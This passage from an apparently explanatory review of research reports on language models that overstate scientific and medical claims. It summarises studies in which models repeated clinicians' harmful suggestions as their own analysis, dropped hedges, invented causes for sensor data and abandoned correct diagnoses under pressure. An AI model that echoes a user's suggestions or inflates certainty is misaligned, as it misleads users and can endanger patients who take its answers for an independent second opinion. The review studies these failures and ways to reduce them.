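With the less restrictive prompt, the average score was between 0.14 and 0.17, or slightly more than two problems per explanation. The models hardly ever confused the order of events. They usually described the unusual day correctly, then attributed it to something like stress, tiredness or social withdrawal. One record, apparently in error, listed 25.67 hours of sleep in a day for a student and classified this as poor sleep. GPT-5 nano noted that the figure was unusual for the student, then suggested explanations.

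Zhu and colleagues conclude that the risk is highest when the evidence is rich enough for a plausible story but too thin to establish a cause. They base this partly on the StudentLife project, which included each student's own deadlines and had the highest overall score. The pattern is less clear in the scores for each amount of evidence, averaged over the three models.

| Project | Basic | Fuller | Fullest |
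| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StudentLife | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.168 |
| GLOBEM | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| CollegeExperience | 0.165 | 0.160 | 0.102 |

With the basic evidence, the three projects scored almost the same. StudentLife ended up highest because extra evidence reduced overreach in the other two projects but not in StudentLife, where adding the deadlines did not make overreach worse. Most of the reduction in the other two came from Llama, whose scores fell close to zero. GPT-5 nano overreached slightly more with the fullest evidence than with the basic evidence in all three projects, so the conclusion fits that model best. For the other models, a safer reading is that more data doesn't reliably prevent invented causes.

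The form of the question may matter as much as the evidence. Both prompts asked what might have contributed to the unusual day, which assumes that the data can suggest an answer. Nobody has compared this wording with a neutral request to describe the day. The question "Why do older adults sleep longer after an evening walk?" also assumes a causal claim that the walking study can't support, so a model has to reject the premise to answer faithfully.

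The scores also depend on one judge, Claude. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 explanations and agreed with each other 75% of the time on whether there was any overreach, but they don't report how well they agreed with Claude.

### Suggestions from the person asking

A question can also contain the answer the person expects. Someone might paste in the evening-walk abstract and write, "So my mother should walk after dinner, shouldn't she?" If the model agrees, its advice may come from the question instead of the study.

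Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in medicine. They used 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models, some of which differed only in how long they reasoned before answering. Each variant listed possible diagnoses and next steps for every case under three conditions, with 20 runs of each:

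1. The model saw only the case.
2. It also saw an expert's reasoning, which included the correct diagnosis.
3. It saw the reasoning of an imaginary inexperienced doctor, which left out the correct diagnosis and recommended some harmful steps.

The prompt told the models to do their own analysis, but after seeing the expert's notes, they listed at least three of the expert's next steps in 54% of runs, up from 20%. The expert's notes also made the correct diagnosis appear in the models' lists 20 percentage points more often, though some of this gain may be copying. The inexperienced doctor's notes made it appear 5 points less often on average and 30 points less often for GPT-4o, but barely affected Gemini 3 Pro.

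Many models also repeated the harmful steps. Of the steps that the researchers' medical raters considered potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in the 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

When Lopez and colleagues argued for a wrong diagnosis, giving reasons affected the models differently. GPT-5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 46% of the time when they gave reasons for the wrong one, and 17% of the time when they merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the correct diagnosis more often after a bare assertion (74%) than after an argument with reasons (43%).

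This study shows one way advice can enter an answer without any evidence behind it, although the models were repeating a user's suggestion, not strengthening a claim from a source, and had no papers to summarise. They presented the suggested steps as part of their own analysis, so a doctor could easily mistake a repeated suggestion for a second opinion.

### Why low temperature helped in one study and not in another

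Setting the temperature to 0 made generalised conclusions less common in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but it made changes in certainty more common in Belem and colleagues' study.

In the first study, older models summarised whole abstracts, while in the second, newer models rewrote single sentences. The studies also used different measures. A summary could move into the past tense and still drop the word "may", so both results could be right even for the same model.

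How temperature works suggests another explanation. A model calculates a probability *p* for each possible next word, and the temperature *T* changes these probabilities before the model picks one:

new probability ∝ *p*^(1/*T*)

As *T* falls, the most probable word takes a larger share of the probability, and at 0 the model always chooses it. For a choice between "may be linked" and "is linked", the table shows how often the model would keep the hedge, depending on the hedge's original probability.

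| Temperature | Hedge starts at 55% | Hedge starts at 45% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 43% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature therefore exaggerates whichever tendency the model already has, so it would reduce overstatement in a model that usually keeps the source's wording and increase it in one that usually strengthens claims. This fits the older models fairly well. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a generalised conclusion for only 34 of the 100 medical abstracts, so the narrower wording was probably its most likely choice. To test this explanation, researchers would need to run both measures on the same summaries at several temperatures.

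### Which instructions help

The results for prompts also seem to conflict.

| Study and task | What the model was told | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peters and Chin-Yee, summarising abstracts | Don't introduce inaccuracies. | The odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled. |
| Belem and colleagues, paraphrasing findings | Preserve the meaning, don't hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. | Increases in certainty fell from 26.7% to 19.4% of rewrites, but about 40% of rewrites still changed the certainty in one direction or the other. |
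| Zhu and colleagues, explaining sensor data | Use only the listed evidence, propose no cause that it doesn't support, mention gaps, and hedge. | The overreach score fell by about 60% for GPT-5 nano, 23% to 46% for Llama and 6% to 18% for Qwen. |
| Lopez and colleagues, diagnosing cases | The doctor is unsure or inexperienced. | Repetition of mildly and moderately harmful steps fell by more than 60%, with smaller and less reliable reductions for the most dangerous steps. |

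Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that their accuracy prompt backfired for a reason similar to "ironic rebound" in human psychology, where people told not to think of something then think of it. The other studies make this unlikely as a general rule. When Belem and colleagues added "Do not hallucinate" to an instruction to preserve the meaning, the rate of increased certainty in paraphrases fell slightly, from 25.8% to 24.6%. The strict prompt for sensor data contained several prohibitions and usually worked.

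Length may also help explain why the accuracy prompt backfired, though nobody seems to have checked. If the prompt led to longer, more detailed summaries, each one had more chances to include a present-tense result, and one such result was enough for the whole summary to count as generalised.

The more successful prompts describe the error to avoid. "Don't introduce inaccuracies" doesn't specify that changing "was" to "is" counts as one. By contrast, Belem and colleagues mentioned certainty in their most effective instruction, and Singha Roy and colleagues told research agents to match their claims to the strength of the evidence. These comparisons are across studies, so they don't prove that more specific wording made the difference.

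A specific prompt can also make a score look better than the answers are. The strict prompt for sensor data told the models to hedge and to mention missing data, and several of the judge's 16 questions were about those things. Zhu and colleagues warn that hedging a claim doesn't mean the data support it. For example, "This may suggest stress" still goes too far if nothing in the data points to stress. But the most consistent reductions were in unsupported causes and diagnoses, so the improvement was not only in tone.

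The strict prompt raised Llama's score in some conditions. In one, the score rose from 0.023 to 0.038, an increase of about 64% but roughly one extra problem in every four explanations.

For medical cases, the most effective change was adding a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the doctor's notes. This restored the accuracy that GPT-5 had lost because of misleading notes, and it didn't reduce the benefit of good ones. Someone asking about their mother could similarly write "I don't know whether this applies to her" instead of "she should do this, right?" This is easy to try, though the experiment involved only diagnoses.

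### Retraining, voting and checking

If biased rewards are part of the cause, correcting them should help. *One Bias After Another* tested a way to remove reward models' response to uncertain wording. After the correction, the models preferred a hedged right answer to an unhedged wrong one in 50–81% of comparisons on the exam questions, up from 31–57%. In at least one model, the correction also weakened the useful preference for unhedged right answers over hedged right ones.

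*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* proposes adding training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is the worse one. For drift, each pair might contain two summaries of the same abstract that are identical except that one omits the abstract's "may", with the summary that keeps it marked as better.

Another approach is to make wrong answers expensive. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models on logic puzzles and mathematics, and lets them decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and declining earns nothing. A model that is right with probability *p* gains on average from answering only if

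*p* > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 10, when it is more than 91% sure. The method suits puzzles because a program can check the answer. However, it trains the model to choose between answering and declining, while a summary needs to express many levels of certainty between the two.

A similar reward for summaries would need a judge model that can detect when a summary strengthens a claim. In tests by Chen and colleagues, small judge models usually missed removed hedges, so a reward based on one would often reinforce the change it was meant to discourage. The reward would also have to penalise unnecessary hedges, or the model could score well by adding "may" to every claim.

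Longer reasoning helped some models resist misleading notes. The notes lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 10 percentage points without longer reasoning and by 2 to 4 points at the higher reasoning settings. But more reasoning also made GPT-5 less likely to change its diagnosis. It kept a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when someone argued against it, up from 54%, but accepted a valid correction only 26% of the time, down from 86%.

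Lopez and colleagues also tested a vote that keeps only the recommendations a model makes in more than half of its 20 runs. The table shows the share of harmful steps that the models repeated with this vote and with the changes to the prompt.

| Possible harm | Any of 20 runs, 21 variants | After the vote, 21 variants | Any of 20 runs, 3 models | With changed prompts, 3 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
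| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 53.1% | 20.7% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 19.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 31.1% | 23.5% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 29.6% | 23.5% |

The vote worked best for the most dangerous steps, where prompts helped least. However, it keeps only 73% of the helpful steps and needs many runs for each question. Judging from the percentages, there were only 27 potentially fatal steps, so the figures in the last row are rough. The comparison also overstates the vote's benefit, because the starting figure counts every step that a model repeated in at least one of 20 runs, and a single answer would contain fewer.

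Voting is less promising for reducing drift. It removes errors that a model makes occasionally, but if a model changes "may" to "is" in most of its summaries of an abstract, the majority will be wrong too. Belem and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that are firmer or weaker.

### How to separate the causes

Most of the proposed causes predict that claims will become stronger. To tell these causes apart, researchers could start with the same set of hedged findings and change one factor at a time.

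| What changes | Example | Cause it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | A summary of equal length or half the length | Compression |
| Style | A plain paraphrase or a news story | Genre |
| Subject | Evening walks or an invented drug | Prior belief |
| Question | "What did the study find?" or "Why does walking help?" | Form of the question |
| User's comment | None, a tentative suggestion or a confident one | The user's suggestions |
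| Stage of training | The same model before and after preference training | Preference training |

Some developers of downloadable models publish versions from several stages of training, so outside researchers could run the last test. A version not yet trained to follow instructions would need a few worked examples in its prompt. The comparison would show whether preference training changes how often a model strengthens claims, but not which ratings cause the change.

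Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model on the same pairs of summaries. Ordinary users would rate the summaries for one copy. For the other, people would compare each summary with its source and choose the one that better preserved the source's level of certainty. If the first copy strengthened more claims than the model did before this training, and the second did not, the ordinary users' ratings would be the likely cause.

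The experiment would have to count weakened claims as well as strengthened ones. Otherwise, a change that only made a model hedge more would look like a success. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of strengthened claims would take about 300 findings per condition. A test of prompts at that size is affordable, but training the extra copies would cost more.
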